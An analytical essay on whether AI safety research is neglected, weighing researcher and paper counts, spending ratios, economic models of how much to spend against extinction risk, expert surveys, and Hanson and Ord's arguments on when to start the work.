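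The number of people who want to enter the field has grown much faster. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish technical AI safety fellowships in 2026, according to an estimate from that April. In these programmes, newcomers do research under a mentor. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If the same were true of all fellowships, the 2026 fellows would add 1,600 to 2,000 people to the field, more than the entire 2025 count.

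The field almost certainly won't gain that many researchers. MATS is unusually prestigious, some fellowships are short or remote, and some people presumably take more than one. Employers also lack senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they prefer applicants who can already work independently. The premise that few researchers work on safety may therefore still hold for experienced researchers after it stops holding for newcomers.

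### Conference papers

Paper counts avoid some of these problems because they include a part-time academic's paper whether or not the author belongs to a safety organisation. The largest recent count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), covers 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) published 76.5% of the papers, and three language processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) published 21.1%. The remaining 2.5% come from FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, which focus on ethics and society.

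A language model read each paper's title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. It was told to keep a paper as safety or ethics when in doubt, so that a later check could remove mistakes. This left 8,374 papers. A related model then judged how central safety or ethics was to each paper, and Silva dropped those that raised it only as a side note. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

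| Year | Papers accepted | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose 38-fold in five years, while the number of all papers roughly tripled. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, or 6.0% of all papers, in 2025, when safety papers overtook them. Nearly all the safety papers (97.1%) appeared at the machine learning and language conferences, and only 63 at the three ethics conferences.

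To check the labels, Silva ran samples through a second model from a different company. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper at the first stage 98% of the time, and on whether the concern was central enough 85% of the time. Most papers pass the second test, though, so the models would often agree on it by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.46 on that test. One author then read all 131 disagreements and sided with the original model in 73%. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but such errors couldn't plausibly produce a 38-fold rise.

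The definition of safety could matter more. Silva counts research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, counts even on toy models, so some of these authors may not have had AGI in mind. Papers on interpretability and closely related work made up 32.5% of the safety papers in 2025. Without them there would still be about 865 safety papers that year, or 4.3% of the total, compared with about 15 in 2020, so the rise doesn't depend on counting interpretability.

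A broader definition would give a higher total. Silva compared the results with an earlier study of overlapping conferences by Roytburg and Miller, who also count work on robustness and on explaining a model's decisions as safety research. Of 1,882 papers that they classed as safety, Silva put only 27.3% in the safety class, 31.0% in reliability and 32.1% in general machine learning.

This is also a reason to be careful with an older estimate, popular with people who want more safety research, that 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. That estimate covers AI publications in general, a much larger body of work that includes crop monitoring and medical imaging, while Silva covers ten selective conferences, where one would expect safety researchers to try to publish. The dates also matter. The safety share in the conference study is 3.1% over all six years, close to the top of the older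 range, and it was still 1.5% in 2023. Both figures could be right, but 1 to 3% is several years out of date as a description of leading AI conferences.

### What the papers are about

Most of the growth is in a few topics. Interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422), and training models to behave as intended (398) make up 72% of all safety papers. By contrast, Silva found 28 papers in six years on four topics central to public arguments about catastrophe: scheming and deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, methods of controlling a system that may be misaligned, and biological risks. Silva also found 21 papers on policy and governance, and six on strategy and forecasting.

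These small numbers are limited evidence of how many people work on the subject, because the study covers only the main programmes of the conferences and leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports. Many of the people who test models for dangerous capabilities work at organisations that publish their own reports. In the 2025 staff count, METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute alone have 100 FTEs on evaluations. Economists and lawyers don't usually send papers to machine learning conferences, so the paper count is a poor measure of strategy research as a whole.

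Silva mainly wanted to find out whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, 6 of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Across safety and ethics, 254 papers focus substantially on race, and 139 of them appeared at the three small ethics conferences. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, but stayed at 5 to 7% of ethics research. Seventy-seven papers name Black communities, all of them in ethics. This is a minimum, because the study covered only titles and abstracts.

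Under Silva's definitions, most research on social bias counts as ethics, which partly explains why race is nearly absent from safety papers, as the study acknowledges. But Silva also recorded how each abstract described racial harm, regardless of the paper's class, and only 3 of the 254 race-focused papers used the language of safety. More generally, 11.3% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. Growth in safety papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean more research on how AI affects people.

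### Money

The most quoted comparison of spending, from Barnes's report for Founders Pledge, is $1 on AI safety for every $250 on making AI more capable. Barnes explained on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the ratio compares the roughly $100 million philanthropists spent on safety in 2023 with the roughly $25 billion companies and investors put into building generative AI.

This ratio compares private investment in capability with philanthropic spending on safety, so it leaves out whatever companies and governments spend on safety. The British government committed £100 million to its AI taskforce in 2023, which is more than all the philanthropy in Barnes's figure. If the government had spent the whole sum that year, the ratio would have fallen to roughly 1 to 110. Barnes mentioned the British money but thought public spending was still very small compared with capability spending.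 For companies' own budgets, he guessed a ratio of about 1 to 100 and warned that nobody outside the companies really knows. For example, OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, but he doubted the promise still held.

Some of the work companies do serves both safety and commercial goals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first thought of it as an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Barnes thinks that interpretability could also serve both purposes. Companies already spend a lot on safety if all such work counts, but very little if none of it does. Barnes prefers to ask which problems companies have no commercial reason to solve, and his examples include theoretical work on whether very advanced systems would seek power.

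The ratio is for 2023, and both sides have grown since, so it isn't a reliable figure for 2026. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone spent more than a third as much on computing as Barnes's figure for all of generative AI in 2023. Philanthropic grants for AI safety now run to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If they came to $300 million, Anthropic's computing bill at its current rate would be about 60 times as large, even before counting its competitors. But a proper ratio would have to separate research spending from the cost of serving customers, and the published figures don't allow this.

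Even if spending on capability research is 250 times spending on safety research, that ratio would exaggerate the shortage of safety researchers. Capability research uses enormous numbers of chips, while a philosopher or an economist who studies AGI needs little more than a salary, so the ratio of researchers could be much smaller.

### Which versions of the premise survive

The claim that only a few hundred people work on AI safety was reasonable in 2022 but is now wrong. This weakens the argument from neglect. If returns are logarithmic, growing from 400 people to 1,100 cuts the next person's contribution by nearly two thirds. If the field has 3,000 people, that contribution is little more than a third of what it would be at 1,100.

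Academic AI research no longer ignores safety. The 1,282 papers of 2025 amount to about two for every technical FTE in that year's count, although many of those people rarely publish at conferences. The most likely explanation is that many of the papers come from academics and company researchers whom the count misses. A young machine learning researcher who chooses a safety topic in 2026 is joining a large and recognised part of the discipline.

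Safety research remains small compared with capability research. At the ten conferences, about one paper in 16 was on safety in 2025, and Barnes guessed that the ratio of safety to capability staff was closer to one in a hundred, or worse. These figures measure different things and shouldn't be averaged, but safety is much the smaller field in both. The comparison is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks, because safety research could have enough people even if capability research has far more. As an example of what a few thousand people can do, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* cites the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers by a ChatGPT estimate. A commenter replied that having too few people on AI safety would be much worse than having too many.

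The premise that AGI research is neglected holds up best for strategy and for agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems. About 200 FTEs at known organisations study AGI strategy. Even if twice that many academics also work on it without being counted, the field is small for a subject that covers economics, law, international relations and forecasting. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, although the number of papers rose from about six to about eight. Thousands of new researchers could join AI safety without adding much to either field if they all went into interpretability and red-teaming.

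## How much effort would the stakes justify?

A shortage of researchers only matters if the problem is important. In the formula for the next researcher's contribution, S·k/R, R comes from the counts of people and S stands for the stakes. Calling the stakes "enormous" doesn't help a government decide whether to spend $100 million or $100 billion on the problem. A few economists have tried to estimate the stakes in numbers, using methods that agencies already apply to road safety and air pollution.

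### The price of a 1% risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, the amount people will pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer expected death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death, without knowing whose. US government agencies use roughly this figure to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

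If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and each life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of output (Jones rounds it to 5% of GDP). The calculation counts only people who are already alive.

Jones uses covid-19 as a comparison. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He doesn't put much weight on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

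The $100,000 is the most someone should pay to remove the whole risk for certain, which nobody can guarantee. In slides from July 2025, Jones calls the calculation incomplete because it leaves out how well the spending works, which his full model includes.

### The full model

In the model, a typical American chooses what share s of income to spend on reducing the risk, every year for T years. At the end of that time AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Income equals 1, and the person picks s to maximise

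u(1 − s) + (1 − δ(s))·β·V

The first term is the satisfaction from consuming whatever is left. The second is the chance of surviving, multiplied by the value of the rest of one's life (V) and by a discount (β) because those years come later. Spending more lowers the first term and raises the second.

The risk of extinction depends on spending as follows:

δ(s) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αs)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. To choose α, Jones asks what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on reducing it. This gives α = −T·ln(1 − ξ).

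| Quantity | Main value | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Fraction of that share removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million, or 180 years of consumption | $5 to 15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The best s is the point where one more dollar costs as much satisfaction as it saves on average. With Jones's assumptions about satisfaction, this happens when

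e^(αs) = α·φ·δ₀·β·V·(1 − s)²

where V is in years of consumption. The squared term is there because giving up a dollar hurts more as people get poorer. At the main values, α is 6.93. A 40-year-old will have 30 years left when the risk arrives, rather than 40, so V falls from 180 to 135, and discounting at 1% a year brings it to about 122. The equation becomes

e^(6.93s) = 4.23·(1 − s)²

and s = 0.158 solves it, since both sides are then about 3.0. The best amount is therefore 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

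Halving the initial risk lowers the answer to 8.3%. The answer is 5.9% if money can remove only 20% of the risk, and 7.2% if a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable part. Giving weight to one future generation, the same size as the present one, raises the answer to 29.5%.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and 65.1% of the runs gave at least 1%, which Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion a year for the US. The 65.1% is the share of combinations within ranges that Jones chose, with every value in each range treated as equally likely, so it is not the probability that spending this much is right. Jones's wording became more careful as he revised the paper. In the January 2025 draft, he called it "optimal" to invest at least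 1% of GDP in most scenarios, while in the March version he says only that such spending "can be justified".

### When the best amount is zero

In 33.1% of the runs, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones's rule is that spending is worthwhile only if ξ·T·W is greater than 1, where W is the value of removing all the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's GDP.

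With the main values, W is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1% rather than 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the country should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk as Jones assumes. The rule is an approximation; under the exact equation, the cut-off is a risk of about 0.24%.

### A problem with the units

The full model's results are hard to reconcile with the simple calculation, in which removing the whole 1% risk for certain is worth $100,000 a person, or about 12% of GDP a year for ten years. In the full model, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which removes only a third of the risk. Each person would pay about $134,000 for a reduction worth about $33,000 by the simple calculation.

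The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model values a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as only one year's worth. If all ten years are counted, the 4.23 in the equation becomes 0.423, and the best amount to spend at Jones's main values is zero. The risk would have to exceed about 2.4% before any spending was worthwhile. At a risk of 5%, the best amount would be 8.3% of GDP a year, and at 10% it would be 15.8%.

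This problem doesn't affect the simple calculation, because it divides by the number of years. But the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios now holds only if the risk is higher than Jones assumed, the spending is much more effective, or people have some concern for others. Modest concern is enough, since counting one future generation would bring the best amount of spending at a 1% risk to between 2 and 3% of GDP.

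### What a planner would give up

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper they first circulated in 2025, reach a large number by another route. They begin with a tree of scenarios that has four uncertain steps:

- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.
- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions.
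- p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at the start can't correct them later.

The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

p(doom) = p₁·p₂·p₃ + p₁·p₂·(1 − p₃)·p₄

If all four chances are 50%, this comes to 12.5% plus 6.25%, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner find combinations that match public estimates by well-known people, which range from over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky to under 0.01% for Yann LeCun. The economists chose the four inputs as illustrations, and none of these people has endorsed them.

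The second half of the formula covers disasters that come late. An AI might run the economy well for decades while side effects such as pollution build up, and then fail to change course because its goals are fixed. Jones, by contrast, treats the risk as a single event.

Growiec and Prettner then imagine a benevolent planner who decides on behalf of humanity. They ask how much risk the planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to eliminate that risk. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to eliminate even a 1% risk. In some cases where the risk can't be eliminated, the planner would rather not develop transformative AI.

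A simplified example shows why avoiding a 1% risk can be worth so much. One of Growiec and Prettner's formulas for satisfaction, for a planner strongly averse to risk, is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence. At twelve times subsistence, satisfaction is 0.917, so a 1% chance of immediate extinction lowers expected satisfaction by about 0.009. Giving up 10% of consumption lowers it by about the same amount. At 120 times subsistence, extra consumption adds almost nothing to satisfaction, so the planner would give up more than half of all consumption to avoid the same risk.

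How much effort the stakes justify depends on whether satisfaction has an upper limit. If it has none, a large enough economic boom can outweigh a substantial chance of extinction. In a 2024 paper, Jones found that people with one standard kind of preferences would accept a 33% risk of extinction in return for growth of 10% a year. With more cautious preferences, the figure fell to 2% or less. Growiec and Prettner report that the planner in their model would still pay a great deal for safety when satisfaction has no limit. They also warn that they infer humanity's attitude to extinction from how individuals spread their spending over time, and that the two may be only weakly related.

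The two papers differ mainly because they ask different questions. Growiec and Prettner ask what it would be worth to eliminate the risk. Jones asks how much to spend when half of the risk can't be removed and each dollar reduces the rest by less than the one before. Growiec and Prettner's planner also gives up a share of consumption in an economy that AI may have made far richer, while Jones's typical American pays out of present income. A willingness to give up 10% of consumption is therefore an upper limit on what safety is worth, and we can't set a budget from it without knowing what the money would achieve. Growiec and Prettner conclude that current work on AI safety is insufficient, which is plausible, but their model doesn't show how well that work succeeds.

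### What AI researchers believe

Both calculations need a probability. It often comes from surveys that AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run since 2016. The group published the fourth survey in September 2026, with answers from December 2024.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a survey of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. Asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, respondents gave a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

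*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered the general version of the question about existential risk, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median had doubled in a year while the mean rose much less, so the change was mostly in the middle of the field, with no great increase in extreme answers.

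Researchers also expect machines to outdo human workers at every task sooner than they used to. In the first survey, respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. The date was still 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation, and Portfolio reports that the organisers can't fully explain the gap.

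The surveys also included a question about safety research. The share of respondents who thought society should give it more priority than it had at the time was 49% in 2016, 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. This is better evidence on academic attention than any estimate of extinction risk, but the question didn't mention what society would have to give up. It also covered work such as policy research and making models easier to interpret, as well as research on existential risk. The 2023 answers came before most of the recent growth in safety papers, so someone who wanted more research then might be content now.

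In a more recent survey, however, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Someone can want that without wanting more safety researchers, although the two views probably go together.

### How much weight the surveys can bear

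The response rate was 10%, so the people who answered may be unusually worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an example of strong self-selection, with a mean of 50.5% among people who answered an adapted version of the question before a Harvard talk on the subject. The AI Impacts sample is surely much less skewed. In 2023 the organisers checked for such bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Even if every researcher who didn't reply to the latest survey would have answered zero, the mean across everyone invited would still be 1–2%.

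The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field's potential. The survey organisers think staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented, since those companies publish less than they used to. Some of those staff give high estimates of the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%.

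Critics also object to the survey's purpose. Lashkari's slides on Jones's paper, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, quote the author Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calls the surveys part of a "well-funded panic campaign" run by effective altruists. They also quote Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who thinks many of the questions come from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. A funder's motives don't make thousands of answers false, but the answers about automation depended heavily on wording, and the answers about extinction could too.

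A more basic difficulty is that these are judgements about an event that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a record, as an insurer checks estimates of car accidents. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports both remarks. People with strong forecasting records have given much lower numbers, and Growiec and Prettner cite 0.38% for a group of them.

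The survey figures also don't fit Jones's model directly. The general question has no time limit and includes outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future, while the model uses the chance of extinction within about ten years. Suppose a researcher gives the median answer of 10%, attributes half of that to extinction, and places a fifth of the extinction risk in the next decade. The model's input is then 1%, which is Jones's main value. That justifies heavy spending in the model as published, but not once the cost covers all ten years. Hubinger's estimate would justify it in either case.

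Not knowing the probability isn't a reason to treat it as zero. Lashkari notes that some decision rules give extra weight to the worst plausible estimate when the odds are unknown, which would raise spending. But the budget ranges from zero to a sixth of GDP depending on which expert one believes, so it is of limited use by itself.

### What the money would achieve

Nobody has measured how much spending reduces the risk from AI. Jones's assumption that a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk is a placeholder, and he ends his slides by asking what evidence there is. The rough estimates in his papers show how uncertain such numbers are. In March 2025 he assumed that the risk was 1% and that a 1% increase in spending would lower it by 0.01% of its value. In July he assumed that the risk was a tenth as large and that spending was ten times as effective. Both times, he estimated that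 spending 1.8% of GDP would be justified.

More spending could even increase the risk. In *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Jones's paper, one commenter says that many people who try to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. In Jones's formula, however, more spending always lowers the risk.

His formula also makes the first dollars hardly more effective than later ones, which matters a great deal for a field that is still small. At his main values, an extra $1 billion would prevent about 38 expected American deaths, worth $380 million, less than the amount spent. If returns are instead logarithmic, and each doubling of spending removes a hundredth of a 1% risk, going from $1 billion to $2 billion would prevent 34,000 expected deaths, worth $340 billion. This assumption is also a guess, but it is closer to how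 research fields usually behave. So there can be a strong case for expanding a small field even if spending 1% of GDP is hard to justify.

People's choices suggest they value protection from extinction less than Jones does. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) examines US spending on defence against asteroids, which could also destroy civilisation. She roughly estimates that $3 billion lowered the chance of losing the American population over ten years by 12 in a million. With 340 million people, that is about 4,000 fewer expected deaths, at $0.75 million per death averted, a tenth of the value she takes from Jones for comparison. She still says his main conclusion, that society should invest significantly against the threat from AI, seems "incontrovertible".

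Low spending on asteroid defence doesn't prove that extinction matters less than the sum of individual deaths. Asteroid defence is a public good, so each country would rather let others pay for it, and the public may struggle to judge very small risks. Both problems are worse for AI. Chevalier adds that if one country slows its AI development for safety, others might speed theirs up. Her comparison shows that governments probably won't spend as much as Jones's method implies, but it doesn't show that they shouldn't.

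### Tiny probabilities and vast outcomes

Many arguments for reducing existential risk rely on the huge number of people who might live in the future. If humanity's survival would allow 10²⁰ future lives, then a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing it is worth 100 million lives on average. By this arithmetic, it would be better to take that chance than to save a million people for certain. Many philosophers think this reasoning is flawed. Someone who always follows it can end up giving everything to whoever promises the largest reward, however unlikely they are to deliver it. This problem is known as Pascal's mugging.

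One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk such men don't worry about. But one can divide any large risk into many small ones and then ignore each of them.

This objection barely applies to Jones's argument. He considers the deaths of people now alive, valuing each life as any other safety policy would, and his main probability is 1%, a hundred times Buffon's threshold. Giving weight to one more generation doesn't bring in vast numbers either. The objection does apply to anyone who thinks the risk is one in a billion but wants large spending anyway because of trillions of future people. It doesn't count against the work of individual researchers, even though each has only a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe. Countries have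 good reason to employ road-safety engineers, although a single engineer also makes only a tiny difference to any one driver's chances.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different criticism. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argues that a high level of existential risk makes it less valuable to reduce the risk now. Suppose that each century of human existence has value v and that humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is then

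v·(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% a century, the expected value of the future is four centuries' worth, and removing this century's risk entirely raises it to five. With a risk of 10%, it rises from nine to ten. The gain is one century's worth either way, far less than the astronomical figures that writers such as Bostrom have in mind, because later dangers would probably end humanity anyway. Thorstad allows that the gain could be much larger if the risk falls sharply after the present period and stays low, but he thinks people who assume such a fall need to argue for it.

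That argument doesn't count against Jones, because his calculations cover only the next few decades of existing people's lives. A century of human life is worth far more than anything he proposes to spend.

Thorstad also argues that published estimates of existential risk often rest on thin evidence, and that the case for danger from AI depends heavily on the idea that machines will rapidly improve their own intelligence, although improvements tend to get harder as a field advances. This criticism does affect Jones's argument, because if the true risk over the next decade is 0.1%, the best amount to spend in his model is zero, with or without the change of units. His case for spending holds without counting future generations, but it requires a substantial near-term risk, and the evidence for that is still mostly expert judgement.

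### From dollars to researchers

Even a reliable figure for spending wouldn't show how many researchers the field can usefully employ. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, 1% of US GDP would pay for about 1.5 million of them, over a thousand times the 2025 count of people in AI safety. Supervisors are already scarce, so the field couldn't quickly absorb even a small part of that number. A separate question is whether the money would do more good now or later.

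Much of the money might not go to research. The 4% of GDP that the United States gave up during the pandemic was mostly lost output, and only a small part went to scientists. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk from AI would also affect how fast companies develop it, so some of the loss could come from slower progress. Other money could go to computer security, inspections or defences against engineered viruses.

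A modest expansion is much easier to justify. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A researcher who costs $200,000 a year therefore needs to lower the chance of extinction by only 1 part in 17 billion to be worth the money, and 10,000 such researchers would together need to lower it by about 1 part in 1.7 million. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the calculation doesn't show that any particular researcher would achieve it. But anyone who opposes adding a few thousand researchers because of the cost has to believe either that the risk is negligible or that the researchers' work would do almost nothing to reduce it.

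## Should speculative concerns be left to a few academics?

From 2011 to 2013, Alexander Kruel emailed scientists to learn what academics thought about AGI and its risks. He published the replies under the name XiXiDu on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. LessWrong's list names 36 people, including Shane Legg, who had proposed the term AGI, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

Kruel asked his interviewees for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. He asked how likely such a system was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, and how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. He also asked whether the world should spend less, a little more or vastly more on the problem. His questions changed over time. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the last set, in which he also asked whether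 AI would one day far outperform humans at academic research.

Replies from computer scientists differed widely. Peter Bentley of University College London thought the only danger was AI so stupid that it killed people by accident. He called the idea "blown up out of all proportion", and wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog. Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, ranked the risk low because he thought other causes of extinction, such as climate problems or microbes, were so much more likely that if humanity survived those, surviving AI would be comparatively easy. David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina was surprised that more people weren't concerned, but he wasn't worried himself because AI's unsolved problems seemed so hard.

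Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 0.01%. But he thought people were less aware of the risk than they should be. He proposed spending a "little more" money immediately, then "much" more and eventually "vastly" more as AGI came closer. He estimated a 10% chance that machines would be able to do about 80% of human jobs by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050.

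The 36 people who replied to an unsolicited email are not a representative sample, and the question about extinction assumed an AI that could rewrite itself and had not been proved safe. But their replies show that a low estimate of the risk doesn't settle how much research there should be. Nilsson thought the risk was tiny and still wanted more work. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing even a 0.01% risk is worth $1,000 to each person. Plaisted and Bentley argued mainly that AGI seemed far away, which bears on when research should start.

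### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years in AI research before moving to economics, gave the fullest version of that argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He expected AI to become a large part of the world and eventually to deserve a fair amount of effort. But he thought 2019 was too early, because people would know more later and money saved in the meantime would grow.

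Hanson thought it makes sense to build a field only shortly before anyone needs it. To show how strange early work can look, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to start a field to study nuclear war or police invasions of privacy. Someone who wants to start a field now has to show that building it will take roughly as long as the time until people will use it.

The philosopher Toby Ord had already examined the same question in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, and he accepted much of this. He wrote that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe may find that the main danger was elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Investment returns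 also favour waiting, since money growing at 3% a year after inflation doubles in about 24 years.

However, Ord found that some kinds of work are more valuable when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, the sooner someone notices, the less effort it wastes. Training is useful for the rest of a career. Recruits can recruit others, so an hour spent on recruitment early might well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence. If every step depends on the result of the one before, a hundred people can't do in one year what ten can do in ten.

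Ord was least certain about the argument from sequence, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. The argument from training is stronger. A student who begins a doctorate in 2026 will finish around 2031 and may need several more years before supervising others. If the field needs experienced supervisors in 2036, it has to recruit them about now. AI safety already has more beginners than its senior researchers can supervise, as one would expect when a field recruits late and then grows fast.

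A field that does no research also has trouble recruiting people. A commenter on Ord's essay pointed out that people who want to do research are drawn to interesting work, and that just talking about doing research attracts people who like to talk. Ord thought some early technical work could give the subject enough academic credibility to bring in mainstream academics, who would then do far more work than the pioneers.

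So Hanson and Ord agree on more than their conclusions suggest, and Hanson's test is reasonable. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away can pass it by doing almost nothing, while someone who expects AGI in fifteen years has to start training people now. The year 1000 example is persuasive mainly because that year was more than nine centuries before nuclear weapons.

### Whether useful work needs a concrete design

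Hanson also doubted that anyone could do much useful safety work without a particular system to examine. Engineers who design a nuclear plant consider everything that could go wrong with it, including pairs of failures, such as a burst pipe and a broken strut. Most of these accidents never happen, so Hanson accepted that people can usefully study dangers that don't yet exist. But the engineers work from a detailed plan, and an abstract description of an "advanced AI" doesn't identify the parts that could fail.

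For this reason he separated solving actual problems from thinking in general about what might go wrong. Nearly all the effort should eventually go into actual problems, and most of that work has to wait until the systems exist. For the general thinking, he told AI Impacts that 100 people were probably enough and even 10 might be. The number should never be zero, because somebody has to know enough about the subject to ask whether it is time to work on it.

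Hanson's limit of 100 people was for abstract thinking, not for the whole field. He was happy for people in 2019 to work on existing problems such as deepfakes and hacking tools. Most recent AI safety papers are about real models, so his limit would not apply to them. Agent foundations is much closer to what he meant by abstract thinking, but so few papers on it reach the leading conferences that it may well have fewer than 100 people.

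Hanson had no objection to research on present systems if AGI would come from similar techniques, as one of his interviewers suggested it might. But he thought these techniques were unlikely to produce human-level AI within twenty years.

Waiting for visible failures also works only if people can survive the early ones. Car crashes are small and frequent, so people can learn from each one. Hanson admitted that some problems are different. For example, two countries may be better off banning a weapon by treaty before either builds it. He doubted that many AI problems would be like this, but he didn't claim to know what proportion would be. Even a small proportion matters if one failure could be catastrophic.

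Ord objects in *Broad Timelines* that people probably won't know when transformative AI will arrive until it does, and that by then only blunt, hasty responses will be possible. By "transformative" he means AI that changes civilisation dramatically, for instance by making half of all people permanently unemployable. Hanson expects clear warning signs while there is still time to act on them, but whether they come that early depends on how suddenly AI improves.

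### Lumpiness

Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who used to share a blog with Hanson, argued for an extremely lumpy scenario called "foom", in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can influence it once it starts. Hanson accepted that this would justify early work. If the jump could come at any time and nobody could act afterwards, people would have to prepare beforehand.

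His example supposes that AGI is 200 years away on average. If it comes in one jump that is equally likely every year, there is a 1-in-200 chance, or 0.5%, that it comes next year. Hanson thought that was high enough to justify doing something. The chance that it comes within twenty years is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

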